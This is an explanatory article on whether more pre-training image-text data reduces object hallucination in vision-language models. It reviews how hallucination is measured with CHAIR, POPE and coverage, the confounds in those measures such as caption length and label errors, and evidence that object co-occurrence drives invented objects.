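# Does scaling up pre-training data reduce object hallucination in vision-language models?

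## What are object hallucination and pre-training scale?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text about it. Object hallucination occurs when a VLM names or affirms an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example, in which a captioning model described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although the photograph has no bench.

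A bench is a reasonable guess for a scene like that, so the mistake is hard to spot for anyone who cannot see the picture. That includes blind people who use automatic captions, many of whom would rather have a short caption than a wrong one. Other cases look more like plain misrecognition. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one model described a large printer as a pair of scissors on a piece of paper.

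Developers train VLMs on very large collections of images with accompanying text. Using more data reduces object hallucination, mostly with unfamiliar objects, but does not eliminate it. Dai and colleagues took a captioning model and added a round of pre-training on about three million image-text pairs. On everyday images similar to the model's captioning examples, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 11.6% to 10.9%. On images of objects that those examples rarely or never covered, it fell from 33.5% to 14.5%.

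### How a vision-language model works

A typical VLM has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out in order:

- The vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), often one for each small patch of the picture.
- The connecting layer converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
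- The language model takes the converted vectors together with any text and produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the image vectors join the language model's input like any other tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. Each new word therefore depends on both the picture and the words already written, and sometimes those words have more influence than the picture. Researchers use the term "language prior" for a model's tendency to produce likely words regardless of what the image shows.

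The connecting layer varies more than the other parts. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes three designs. LLaVA and Qwen2-VL use a small network that translates the image vectors. BLIP-2 uses a set of learned queries to extract and compress information from the vectors. Flamingo lets image and text interact inside several layers of the language model.

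### How developers train one

Training happens in stages, and most of them use image-text pairs. A pair is one image with a caption, or with text that appeared beside it on a web page.

The vision encoder is usually trained first. CLIP, a widely reused encoder, learned from 400 million image-text pairs through contrastive training. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching images and text together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. The encoders learn to match text with images, but they are not trained to generate text.

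Writing comes with generative pre-training. Here the model receives an image and the beginning of its text, and has to predict the next word. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

loss = − Σ log p(next word | image, earlier words)

The sum runs over the words of the text. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual next word.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller dataset. Captioning models are trained on images with carefully written captions, while models that answer requests go through instruction tuning, which uses questions or requests about images paired with good answers.

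Recent models follow the same outline with more steps. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built from an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, and an existing language model. The developers first trained only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, and ran two further stages to handle longer inputs. After that, they fine-tuned the model, trained it to imitate stronger models, and applied reinforcement learning. The trillion-token stage already included questions and answers about images, as well as plain text, so pre-training and instruction tuning are less distinct than they used to be.

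### What "more data" can mean

Training has several stages, and data amounts from different stages are not directly comparable, so a claim that a model saw more data is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. According to *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* (2021), CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, used 400 million and 1.8 billion images, respectively, for contrastive training. The paper's own largest run used 200 million images to pre-train a captioning model.

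In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, even the model with "no added pre-training" had a CLIP encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Generative pre-training on three million more pairs increased that total by less than 1%, but the rate of invented objects on unfamiliar images fell by more than half.

The number of pairs also differs from the number of images. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports 413,915 captions for 82,783 images in the training portion of COCO Captions, a standard captioning dataset, or five pairs per image. A developer could double the number of pairs by commissioning five more captions for each image, without adding any new scenes.

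A model can pass over the same dataset many times, and developers often report the number of examples seen, which counts every pass. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) separated dataset size from examples seen in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained one encoder on a single pass over 100 billion image-text pairs and another on ten passes over 10 billion, with the same computing budget. On a test of identifying where in the world a household photograph was taken, the first scored 41.7% and the second 35.9%. The test did not measure hallucination, but it shows that new pairs can help more than repeated ones.

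Finally, a dataset can become more varied without growing much. Qwen Team grouped their training images by visual similarity, looked for thinly covered regions, and added data there. They also removed examples with near-duplicate captions, which makes a dataset smaller and, if it works, no less varied. They report tokens instead of pairs, so their trillion tokens can't easily be converted into a number of images.

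### COCO Captions and NoCaps

COCO Captions is one of two datasets that appear often in research on object hallucination. Its photographs come from Flickr searches for pairs of objects from 80 everyday categories, such as people, dogs, bicycles and couches, and for various types of scene. Researchers commonly fine-tune a captioning model on COCO's training images and then test it on other COCO images, so the test images resemble the training images.

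NoCaps is meant to contain them. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *nocaps*, took 15,100 pictures from Open Images, a collection with labels for 600 types of object. Nearly 400 of those types appear rarely or never in COCO's captions. The dataset has three subsets:

- In-domain images contain only objects that COCO's captions describe often.
- Near-domain images mix those with unfamiliar objects.
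- Out-of-domain images contain no objects from the familiar group.

A model that has learned to write captions only from COCO tends to mistake unfamiliar objects for ones it knows. In examples from Agrawal and colleagues, such a model described a man holding up a gun as a man holding a baseball bat, and a dolphin's fin as a bird.

"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar from the COCO captions used for fine-tuning. A large pre-training set may well include thousands of dolphin images from the web. The out-of-domain images are therefore a good place to look for a benefit from pre-training, because a model that names a dolphin correctly probably did not learn the word from the fine-tuning captions.

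### Counting invented objects in captions

The most common measure for captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues defined two versions:

CHAIR_i = (mentioned objects that are absent from the image) / (all mentioned objects)

CHAIR_s = (captions with at least one absent object) / (all captions)

Lower is better for both, and papers usually give them as percentages. To compute them on COCO, a program uses a list of synonyms to find words that match one of the 80 categories. "Player" counts as a person, but "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The program then checks each object against COCO's object labels and the human captions for that image. It needs both sources because people leave things out of captions and the labels are sometimes narrower than ordinary speech. For example, COCO labels dining tables, but people also write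 "table" when they see a coffee table.

Suppose a model writes two captions. Caption A mentions a dog, a cat, a couch and a lamp, but its image has no cat. Caption B mentions a person and a bicycle, and both are in its image. "Lamp" is not one of COCO's 80 categories, so CHAIR ignores it whether or not the image contains one. That leaves five mentioned objects, one of which is absent, so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%.

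The 1/5 comes from pooling the objects of all captions before dividing, which is how CHAIR works on COCO according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). AMBER, a later benchmark, scores each response separately and averages the scores. With that method, caption A would get 1/3 and caption B would get 0, for an average of 1/6. Two papers can therefore report different CHAIR_i values for the same captions.

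The categories can also vary by dataset. For NoCaps, Dai and colleagues merged the 600 Open Images types into 139, so a CHAIR score on NoCaps is not strictly comparable with one on COCO. Comparing two models on the same dataset is safer.

CHAIR only penalizes what a caption gets wrong. Coverage measures how much of the image the caption mentions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, define it like this:

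coverage = (objects in the image that the response mentions) / (all annotated objects in the image)

If the annotators had listed a dog, a couch, a rug and a window in caption A's image, the caption would have a coverage of 2/4. The caption "a dog" would lower CHAIR_i to zero, but it would also lower coverage to 1/4. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out that a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little.

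Many captioning papers report neither measure and rely on CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh designed to capture agreement with human descriptions (*CIDEr*, 2014). It compares a caption with several human captions of the same image by matching sequences of one to four words, giving less weight to sequences that appear in the captions of many different images. A higher score means more overlap with the human captions, which doesn't guarantee that the caption is accurate. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54.

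### Asking about objects directly

The other common approach is to ask the model yes-or-no questions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a benchmark of this kind called POPE, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their main test used 500 COCO images and six questions per image, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. POPE has three question sets, which differ in how they select the absent objects:

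- The random set draws them by chance.
- The popular set uses the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial set uses objects that often appear together with what is in the image, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a computer mouse.

The adversarial questions are usually the hardest, because co-occurrence in the training data makes the wrong answer plausible.

The most direct measure of hallucination is the true negative rate (TNR), the share of questions about absent objects that the model correctly answers "no." Accuracy can obscure a low TNR. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every adversarial question, which gave it an accuracy of 50% and a TNR of zero. InstructBLIP, the best model in the same comparison, fell from 89% accuracy on the random set to 74% on the adversarial set. Its TNR, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, fell further, from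 about 84% to about 55%.

Newer models do far better on POPE, but their scores depend heavily on which images the questions are about. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched billions of web images for pictures that lead VLMs to affirm absent objects, and used them to build a benchmark, DASH-B. Three openly available models had an average TNR of 96% on POPE, which uses familiar objects from COCO, and 49% on DASH-B. The DASH-B images were chosen because they had already caused this error in other models, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how often the error happens in ordinary use.

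## When does a lower hallucination score mislead?

A hallucination score can improve without the model getting better at recognizing what is in an image. The choice of test images can cause this, as the gap between POPE and DASH-B suggests. Caption length, question type and label errors can too. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they attribute a better score to more training data.

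### Caption length

Changing the prompt alone can change a model's hallucination score. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked the same models for short and detailed captions of COCO images. InstructBLIP mentioned an absent object in 3.1% of its captions when given the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image," and in 60.9% when asked for a detailed description. Its CHAIR_i rose from 2.4% to 27.0%.

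The prompt also changed how InstructBLIP compared with mPLUG-Owl, whose CHAIR_i was 22.8% for the short prompt and 26.0% for the detailed one. InstructBLIP's score was about one-ninth of mPLUG-Owl's on the short prompt but slightly higher on the detailed one. *Hal-Eval* (2024) also reports that output length affects how models compare.

Cutting captions short also lowers the hallucination score. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on descriptions of 400 COCO images, with a limit of either 64 or 128 tokens. With the lower limit, captions averaged 50 words and CHAIR_s was 28%. With the higher limit, they averaged 84 words and CHAIR_s was 51%. The model always picked the most likely next token, so the shorter captions were just the beginnings of the longer ones.

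Part of this increase is arithmetic. Suppose that each object a model mentions has the same probability p of being absent, independently of the others. The probability that a caption with n objects contains at least one error is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each object mentioned in a caption has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, about 10% of captions that mention two objects will contain at least one hallucination, compared with 30% of captions that mention seven. CHAIR_s, which measures this percentage, triples even though the model is no more likely to be wrong about any given object.

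CHAIR_i doesn't have this problem, but it often rises with caption length too, because captions usually start with the most obvious objects. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found that LLaVA-1.5 gives less weight to the image and more to its own text as a caption gets longer.

Here is a small example with ten images, each containing five objects. A model mentions five different objects per caption. Among the first two objects in each caption, one of 20 is wrong, and among the other three, six of 30 are wrong. The seven errors are in seven different captions. Now suppose that someone cuts every caption after the second object:

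| | Full captions | Cut after two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 50 | 20 |
| Absent objects mentioned | 7 | 1 |
| CHAIR_i | 14% | 5% |
| CHAIR_s | 70% | 10% |
| Coverage | 86% | 38% |

Both CHAIR scores improve a lot, but the model hasn't changed at all. Only coverage reveals what happened.

However, errors don't always keep increasing toward the end of a caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided detailed captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with a human description of the image. Contradictions were most common in the middle two quarters. In the last quarter, three of the six models contradicted the description less often than in the first, but all six wrote more sentences that matched nothing in it, such as remarks about a calm atmosphere. Some of these sentences may have been correct details that the human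 left out. Remarks about atmosphere add words without adding objects, so two captions with the same word count can carry very different risks of error, and it is better to compare captions by the number of objects they mention.

### Fixes that make models say less

Many methods for reducing hallucination also reduce coverage. Jung and colleagues applied four existing methods to LLaVA-1.5 and measured precision, which is 1 − CHAIR_i, and recall, or coverage. PAI, which increases the model's attention to the image, raised precision from 84.7% to 90.6% but lowered recall from 79.5% to 72.4%. Volcano, which has the model revise its own answer, also raised precision and lowered recall, but by less. The other two, OPERA and VCD, slightly lowered both.

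A lower hallucination score can mislead when the training examples teach the model to write shorter captions. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one way of building fine-tuning data for Qwen2-VL-7B produced preferred answers about half as long as the rejected ones. The fine-tuned model hallucinated less, but its captions were over 70% shorter. Two other ways of building the data also reduced hallucination, and in the paper's example they kept the caption closer to its original length.

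A drop in CHAIR_s may be misleading if CHAIR_i stays the same. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a method called VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 53% to 36% with captions about 18% shorter, but its CHAIR_i was no better than the unmodified model's. Similarly, in *EVA-Cap* (2026), rewarding a video captioning model for precision made its captions shorter and reduced the total number of hallucinations, but the rate per thousand tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9.

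Setting the same token limit for every model only partly controls for caption length. With a limit of 64 tokens, Sandhu and colleagues measured a CHAIR_s of 21.5% for their method and 28% for the unmodified LLaVA. But their method's captions averaged 28 words and the unmodified model's averaged 50, so some of the improvement could come from shorter captions.

Hallucination can fall with little loss of coverage. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP with a reward that combined precision and coverage, and CHAIR_s fell from 59.1% to 17.8% while coverage only fell from 71.3% to 70.2%. That is much better evidence of a real improvement than a lower CHAIR_s alone. Their comparison of models without this fine-tuning is harder to interpret because LLaVA-NeXT had both a lower CHAIR_s than its predecessor LLaVA (32.0% against 62.7%) and lower coverage (68.2% against 79.6%). Someone who saw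 only the CHAIR scores might credit the newer model's training data with all of the difference.

### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

A model can correctly answer that an object is not in an image and then mention it in a description. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas. The model answered that there were no apples or oranges when asked directly, but when asked to describe the image, it wrote that there were both and said where they were.

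To find out how common such disagreements are, they asked 11 models for detailed descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. Separate language models then judged which of COCO's 80 types of object each description implied were present. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with the POPE ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One likely reason is that question-answering tests implicitly control output length and captioning tests don't, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out.

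Kaul and colleagues included three pairs of models in which the later one generally had more training data, more tasks and a better language model. The later models generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on descriptions of COCO images. The largest difference was between LLaVA versions 1.3 and 1.5. The POPE score rose from 73.0 to 86.1, while the description score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on precision, fell from 76.5 to 66.8. On images from another dataset, Objects365, the later version had the higher description score, 48.4 against 45.9. Because so much changed between versions, neither result isolates the effect of data.

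POPE also asks about only a few absent objects per image. If an image contains three of the 80 types of object, 77 are absent, and a model with a TNR of 95% would wrongly say that about four of them are present. When Kaul and colleagues asked about every type of object in every image, the share of LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers that were correct fell from 82% to 59%. That share could fall without the model getting worse at any single question, because it was asked about many more absent objects.

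A hallucination score can also depend on how a program reads the model's answers. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. The model always began its answers with "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space, which its vocabulary treats as different tokens from "yes" and "no" without a space. On the adversarial set, a program that compared only the model's scores for the lowercase tokens without a space, which the model never produced, gave an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.1. A program that included the tokens the model did produce gave 82.2 for the same answers. This 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement on the adversarial set in five of the six papers they surveyed. None of those papers states how the answers were read, so their improvements may still be real, but comparing scores across papers is risky.

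### Familiar test images

Most VLMs are trained on COCO images and labels, often through other datasets built on them. A good score on COCO may therefore reflect familiarity with this kind of image and its usual objects. Geigle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* that earlier evaluations underestimated hallucination for this reason. They also object to relying on yes/no questions, which they call an untested proxy for what models do when they write freely.

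They used these criticisms to re-examine a popular claim, that grounding objectives reduce hallucination. A grounding objective is a training task that links words to regions of an image. They tested two:

- With referring expressions, the model receives a description such as "the dog on the left" and has to give the coordinates of a box around it, or the reverse.
- With grounded captioning, the model writes a caption that includes coordinates for the objects it mentions.

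Geigle and colleagues tested the plausible idea that a model trained to locate objects, which is called grounding, would invent fewer of them. They built VLMs from three language models, Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B, with the same CLIP vision encoder, and pre-trained the connecting layer on 560,000 image-text pairs. They then trained each base model on 400,000 COCO captions, 23,000 long captions and 170,000 yes/no questions. Other versions differed only in adding one or both of the grounding objectives.

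They tested the models on COCO and on Objects365, which has 365 types of object and was not in the training data. CHAIR's word lists don't cover that many types, so they replaced exact word matching with a program that compares the meanings of phrases. On COCO, its scores closely tracked those of the original CHAIR. This table shows CHAIR_i without grounding objectives and with both of them:

| Language model | COCO, short captions | Objects365, short captions | Objects365, detailed captions |
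|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3.8% → 3.6% | 14.5% → 12.5% | 30.8% → 26.4% |
| Phi-3 | 3.3% → 3.7% | 13.0% → 12.3% | 27.2% → 27.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.7% → 3.6% | 12.4% → 12.6% | 26.1% → 26.1% |

Llama-3 improved on Objects365, but the other two models barely changed. A version of Vicuna with a different connecting layer got worse on detailed captions, from 31.5% to 35.1%. The results on yes/no questions were also mixed. The models had learned to locate objects, but this skill didn't carry over to their captions. That was true even though adding grounded captioning to referring expressions made them considerably better at locating objects.

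Asking the models to include coordinates in their captions lowered CHAIR_i slightly, by up to 2.4 percentage points on Objects365. Coverage there also fell by two to four points, so the models may just have mentioned fewer objects. One model still described a nonexistent woman in a painting and drew a box around her.

Geigle and colleagues conclude that there is no causal link between better grounding and less hallucination. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence allows, since they trained on less data and for fewer steps than usual, and they acknowledge that an effect might appear at a larger scale. Still, their experiment is a good model for testing the effect of data because it changes one part of the training and then evaluates free captions on less familiar images.

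The score also depends on the test images. Without grounding objectives, the Vicuna model answered 81% of adversarial yes/no questions correctly on COCO images. On Objects365 images, it answered 71% correctly for COCO's 80 object types and 64% for the other 285. Familiarity with COCO is probably not the only cause of the drop, because Objects365 also has more labeled objects per image.

Contamination may affect rankings less than scores. Kaul and colleagues ranked their models by descriptions of COCO images and again by descriptions of Objects365 images, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with one outlier excluded. COCO can therefore still be useful for comparing models that have had similar exposure to it.

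### Object lists and wrong labels

CHAIR can also miscount. Kaul and colleagues note that it counts a "toilet seat" as a chair, and "customers" as people even when a caption only says that a fruit display would appeal to customers. Such phrases are more common in long descriptions than in the short captions CHAIR was designed for. Kaul and colleagues estimated CHAIR's precision at 91% and their own method's at 96%, based on a comparison with human judgments.

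POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, for example, the object labeled a motorcycle was a scooter. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. In many of these cases, the original annotators had missed something small, such as a person in the background.

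Neuhaus and Hein corrected the benchmark's wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the random set, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because many of them had matched the original labels.

The TNR was much more stable. InternVL2.5-26B's average TNR, calculated from the published counts, was 85.6% with the old labels and 86.1% with the new ones. But correct labels don't make POPE harder, and many models already score above 90% on both present and absent objects. Augustin and colleagues checked the images behind the remaining false "yes" answers on the original benchmark and found that 22.6% were ambiguous. Small differences between good models on POPE are therefore weak evidence of which one hallucinates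 less.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of data scale would train several models on different pre-training datasets and keep these things the same:

- The architecture, including the vision encoder and the language model. Successive versions of a commercial or open model usually change these along with the data.
- The training objective. Otherwise a better score could come from a different task instead of from more pairs.
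- The fine-tuning data and procedure, which strongly affect how long and how detailed the captions are.
- The length of the captions, ideally measured by the number of objects they mention. If the lengths still differ, coverage should appear next to CHAIR. CIDEr can't replace it, because CIDEr can rise while hallucination gets worse.
- The test images and their labels. None of the images should be in any model's training data. This needs particular care here, because a larger web dataset is more likely to contain the test images.

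Only the pre-training pairs would then differ. Researchers would still need to test the number and variety of pairs separately, since larger web collections are usually more varied too.

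## Why might more image-text pairs reduce invented objects?

A model trained on captions learns which objects tend to appear together. When an image doesn't clearly show whether an object is present, the model may name it because it usually appears with the other things in the scene. More image-text pairs could make this error rarer by improving object recognition or by weakening misleading associations, and Dai and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. These two effects are easy to confuse, but different data would help with each.

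### From co-occurrence to a wrong caption

Take a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and, next to it, a dark shape that is actually a wallet. A model could end up inventing a computer mouse like this:

1. During training, the model receives many images of keyboards with mice, along with captions that mention both. It lowers its loss by giving "mouse" a high probability after "a keyboard and a".
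2. On the new photograph, the vision encoder picks up the keyboard clearly but provides little information about the dark shape.
3. The language model combines that information with the words it has already written, such as "a desk with a keyboard and a".
4. The learned association outweighs the weak visual evidence, and the model writes "mouse".
5. The word "mouse" is now part of the caption, so it influences every word that follows.

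Rohrbach and colleagues measured the effect of that last step by blocking a captioning model from naming absent objects and comparing its captions with those of the unblocked model. The captions were identical up to the first invented object, and the words after it differed 47.3% of the time. Some invented objects also led to others, such as a cat followed by a chair.

More image-text pairs could help in several ways:

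- They could teach the model more objects. A model that has learned from many pictures of wallets is more likely to recognize one.
- They could show familiar objects without their usual partners, such as keyboards on desks with no mouse.
- They could act as data augmentation, which means adding variations of training examples so that a model can't rely on memorizing them. If "sitting at a" is always followed by "table" in the training captions, the model can predict the next word without using the image. If the phrase has many different endings, the image becomes more useful.

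A larger dataset doesn't necessarily do all of this. A million more photographs of ordinary desks would contain some wallets, but most keyboards would still have a mouse next to them.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how an association and visual evidence combine. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of a mouse after seeing the image = odds before × P(visual evidence | mouse) / P(visual evidence | no mouse)

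Suppose 80% of the training images with a keyboard also have a mouse. Before considering the rest of the image, the odds of a mouse are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose also that the encoder's output for the dark shape is three times as likely without a mouse as with one. This reduces the odds to 4/3, a probability of 57%. A model that names every object with a probability above 50% would write "mouse", even though the encoder's output is evidence against one.

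The table shows what happens after different changes to the training:

| | Keyboard images with a mouse | Odds before | Visual evidence | Odds after | Probability of a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 80% | 4 | 1:3 | 1.33 | 57% |
| More pairs of the same kind, same encoder | 80% | 4 | 1:3 | 1.33 | 57% |
| More varied pairs | 50% | 1 | 1:3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Better encoder | 80% | 4 | 1:10 | 0.40 | 29% |

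More samples from the same distribution only make the estimate of 80% more precise, so the model would learn the same association more accurately. With 100 keyboard images, the measured share would typically be off by about four percentage points, and with 10,000, by about 0.4.

More pairs of the same kind could still help by improving the encoder. If 20% of keyboard images have no mouse, a dataset with 100 keyboard images has about 20 counterexamples, and one with 10,000 has about 2,000. The extra counterexamples give the encoder more chances to learn what distinguishes a mouse from a wallet.

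If extra image-text pairs add only quantity, the model should get better at recognizing objects, but when an image is unclear, it should still tend to report objects that usually appear with the ones it recognizes. If the extra pairs add variety, the model should make fewer of these mistakes, even with an equally good encoder. Larger datasets are often more varied too, so a cleaner test would change how often objects appear together while keeping the number of images the same.

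Weakening an association can also make a model miss objects that are present. If 80% of the keyboards in users' photographs have a mouse next to them, then 57% of the images with this visual evidence contain a mouse. A model trained on the more varied pairs would leave out all of those mice. It would invent fewer objects, but its coverage would also fall. The association is most harmful when the images a model has to describe differ from those it was trained on.

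### Do invented objects follow co-occurrence?

Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the influence of language priors by comparing captioning errors with the predictions of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the image alone. The other predicted each word from the previous words alone. They then calculated two scores for the objects that a captioning model named:

- Image consistency is the probability that the image-only model gives to the object.
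- Language consistency is 1 divided by the word's rank among the language-only model's predictions. A word that it ranks first scores 1, and a word that it ranks fourth scores 1/4.

For example, one model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about an image without a fork. The image-only model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language-only model ranked "fork" first. The error therefore seems to have come from the caption's wording rather than from misrecognizing an object.

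Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of one captioning model, TopDown. Without its attention mechanism, which selects regions of the image to focus on, its CHAIR_s was 14.2%. When they also removed the information about separate regions, leaving only a summary of the whole image, CHAIR_s rose to 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more also made errors more consistent with the language-only model. The Bayesian example predicts this, because a model with weaker visual evidence should rely more on its associations.

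Models also made more errors on new combinations of objects. Rohrbach and colleagues used a version of COCO in which none of the object pairs in the test captions appear in the training captions. TopDown's CHAIR_s rose from 8.4% on the standard version to 11.3% on this one, and a simpler model's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Another model, Neural Baby Talk, improved from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had been trained with access to images from the new version. The two versions also have different training and test images, so the unfamiliar pairs may not explain the whole increase.

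Evidence from a model's attention is less reliable. Models can appear to attend less to the image when they mention hallucinated objects than when they mention correct ones, which fits the idea that hallucinations come from language priors. *HaloProbe* (2026) shows that this gap largely disappears when first and later mentions of an object are analyzed separately. Hallucinated objects are more likely to be first mentions, so averaging over all mentions compares groups with different proportions of first and later mentions.

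#### Frequent objects and frequent partners

Li and colleagues, who created POPE, tested whether newer VLMs more often invent common objects and objects that commonly appear alongside those in the image. They counted the invented objects in descriptions by four models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects a model invented in an image were among the ten most frequent in COCO. If all 80 COCO object types were equally likely, ten of them would account for 12.5%.

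In images that contained a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. The equivalent range was 52% to 59% for chairs and 60% to 76% for cars.

These figures don't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of frequency. People and chairs are common in photographs, so they will also be among the objects that appear most often with many others. A model that just named common objects would produce a similar pattern.

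POPE's popular set, based on object frequency, and its adversarial set, based on co-occurrence, provide a better comparison. InstructBLIP's accuracy on the popular set was 81.4%, about halfway between its scores on the random and adversarial sets. MiniGPT-4 scored 77.8% on the random set, 68.3% on the popular set and 66.6% on the adversarial set. Co-occurrence seems to have added considerably to InstructBLIP's errors, while frequency alone accounts for most of MiniGPT-4's drop.

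#### Co-occurrence scores and a theoretical argument

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured co-occurrence for whole captions. For two objects a and b, they calculated:

overlap = (descriptions that mention both a and b) / (descriptions that mention a + descriptions that mention b)

If 100 descriptions mention a mouse, 150 mention a keyboard and 75 mention both, the overlap is 75/(100 + 150), or 0.3. Objects that always appear together have the maximum overlap of 0.5. A caption's score is the sum of the overlaps between each hallucinated object and every other object in the caption.

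Among MiniGPT-4's captions for 5,000 COCO images, those with hallucinations tended to have higher scores. This is weak evidence of a causal link because the score is a sum, so it grows with the number of objects in the caption, and captions with more objects are also more likely to contain an error. The formula as written would also give every caption without hallucinated objects a score of zero, so the comparison must use some variant of it.

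Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that less co-occurrence in the training data leads to fewer errors. They consider two objects and a simple model that predicts them in order, adding its score for the first object to its score for the second. Let ρ be the share of training examples that contain both objects, N the number of training examples, d the number of features, and m a measure of how clearly the features indicate the objects. Their formula for the error on the second object simplifies to:

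error ≈ Φ(−m / √(m + 2d/(ρN)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which increases with the value in parentheses. The proof requires the error to increase with ρ, but in this formula the error decreases, so more co-occurrence makes the simple model more accurate. For instance, with m = 1 and 2d/N = 1, the error is about 33% when ρ is 0.25 and 28% when ρ is 0.5.

The theorem's formula only covers test cases in which the two objects are both present or both absent, so the first object is always a correct clue to the second. It leaves out cases with only one of the objects, such as a keyboard without a mouse, which are the ones that matter for hallucination. The theorem therefore doesn't support the proposed mechanism, although the mechanism could still be right.

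Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model, LURE, to correct descriptions written by other VLMs. They created its training examples by having GPT-3.5 add plausible objects that weren't in the image to accurate descriptions, and by masking objects that were uncertain or came late in the text. LURE lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_s from 26.8% to 19.7%. A version trained without the co-occurrence component lowered it to 22.6%, but both versions had a CHAIR_i of 4.9%.

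Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 itself on the additional data barely changed its CHAIR_i, from 7.3% to 7.2%, and raised its CHAIR_s to 31.0%. The data was much more useful for training a model to correct mistakes than for training MiniGPT-4 further.

#### Changing one object in the image

The strongest evidence for a causal effect comes from editing images. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 1,387 edited images from 757 COCO photographs, using an image generator to replace an object with one that rarely appears in that setting. They asked VLMs about absent objects that often accompany the replaced object. In the earlier example, they would ask about the mouse before and after replacing the keyboard.

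Co-occurrence seems to affect some models' answers, because replacing the keyboard made them more accurate. Kimi-VL's accuracy on these questions rose from 75.2% to 85.4%, so its wrong "yes" answers fell by about 40%. InternVL2.5-8B improved from 72.4% to 79.5%. The effect was small for LLaVA-NeXT, which went from 81.1% to 82.2%, and almost zero for LLaVA-OneVision, which was already at 94.8%.

Editing can also change other parts of an image, so Xu and colleagues removed poor edits by hand to limit this. Their results still suggest that objects that often appear with the invented one cause a substantial share of the errors in some models and very few in others. Most of Kimi-VL's errors remained after the edit, so co-occurrence with the replaced object can't be the only cause.

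### Which training stage creates the associations?

More pre-training pairs can weaken an association only if later training doesn't restore it. Li and colleagues used COCO's statistics because many instruction-tuning datasets are built from COCO images. Their results therefore provide little evidence about associations learned from the much larger pre-training datasets.

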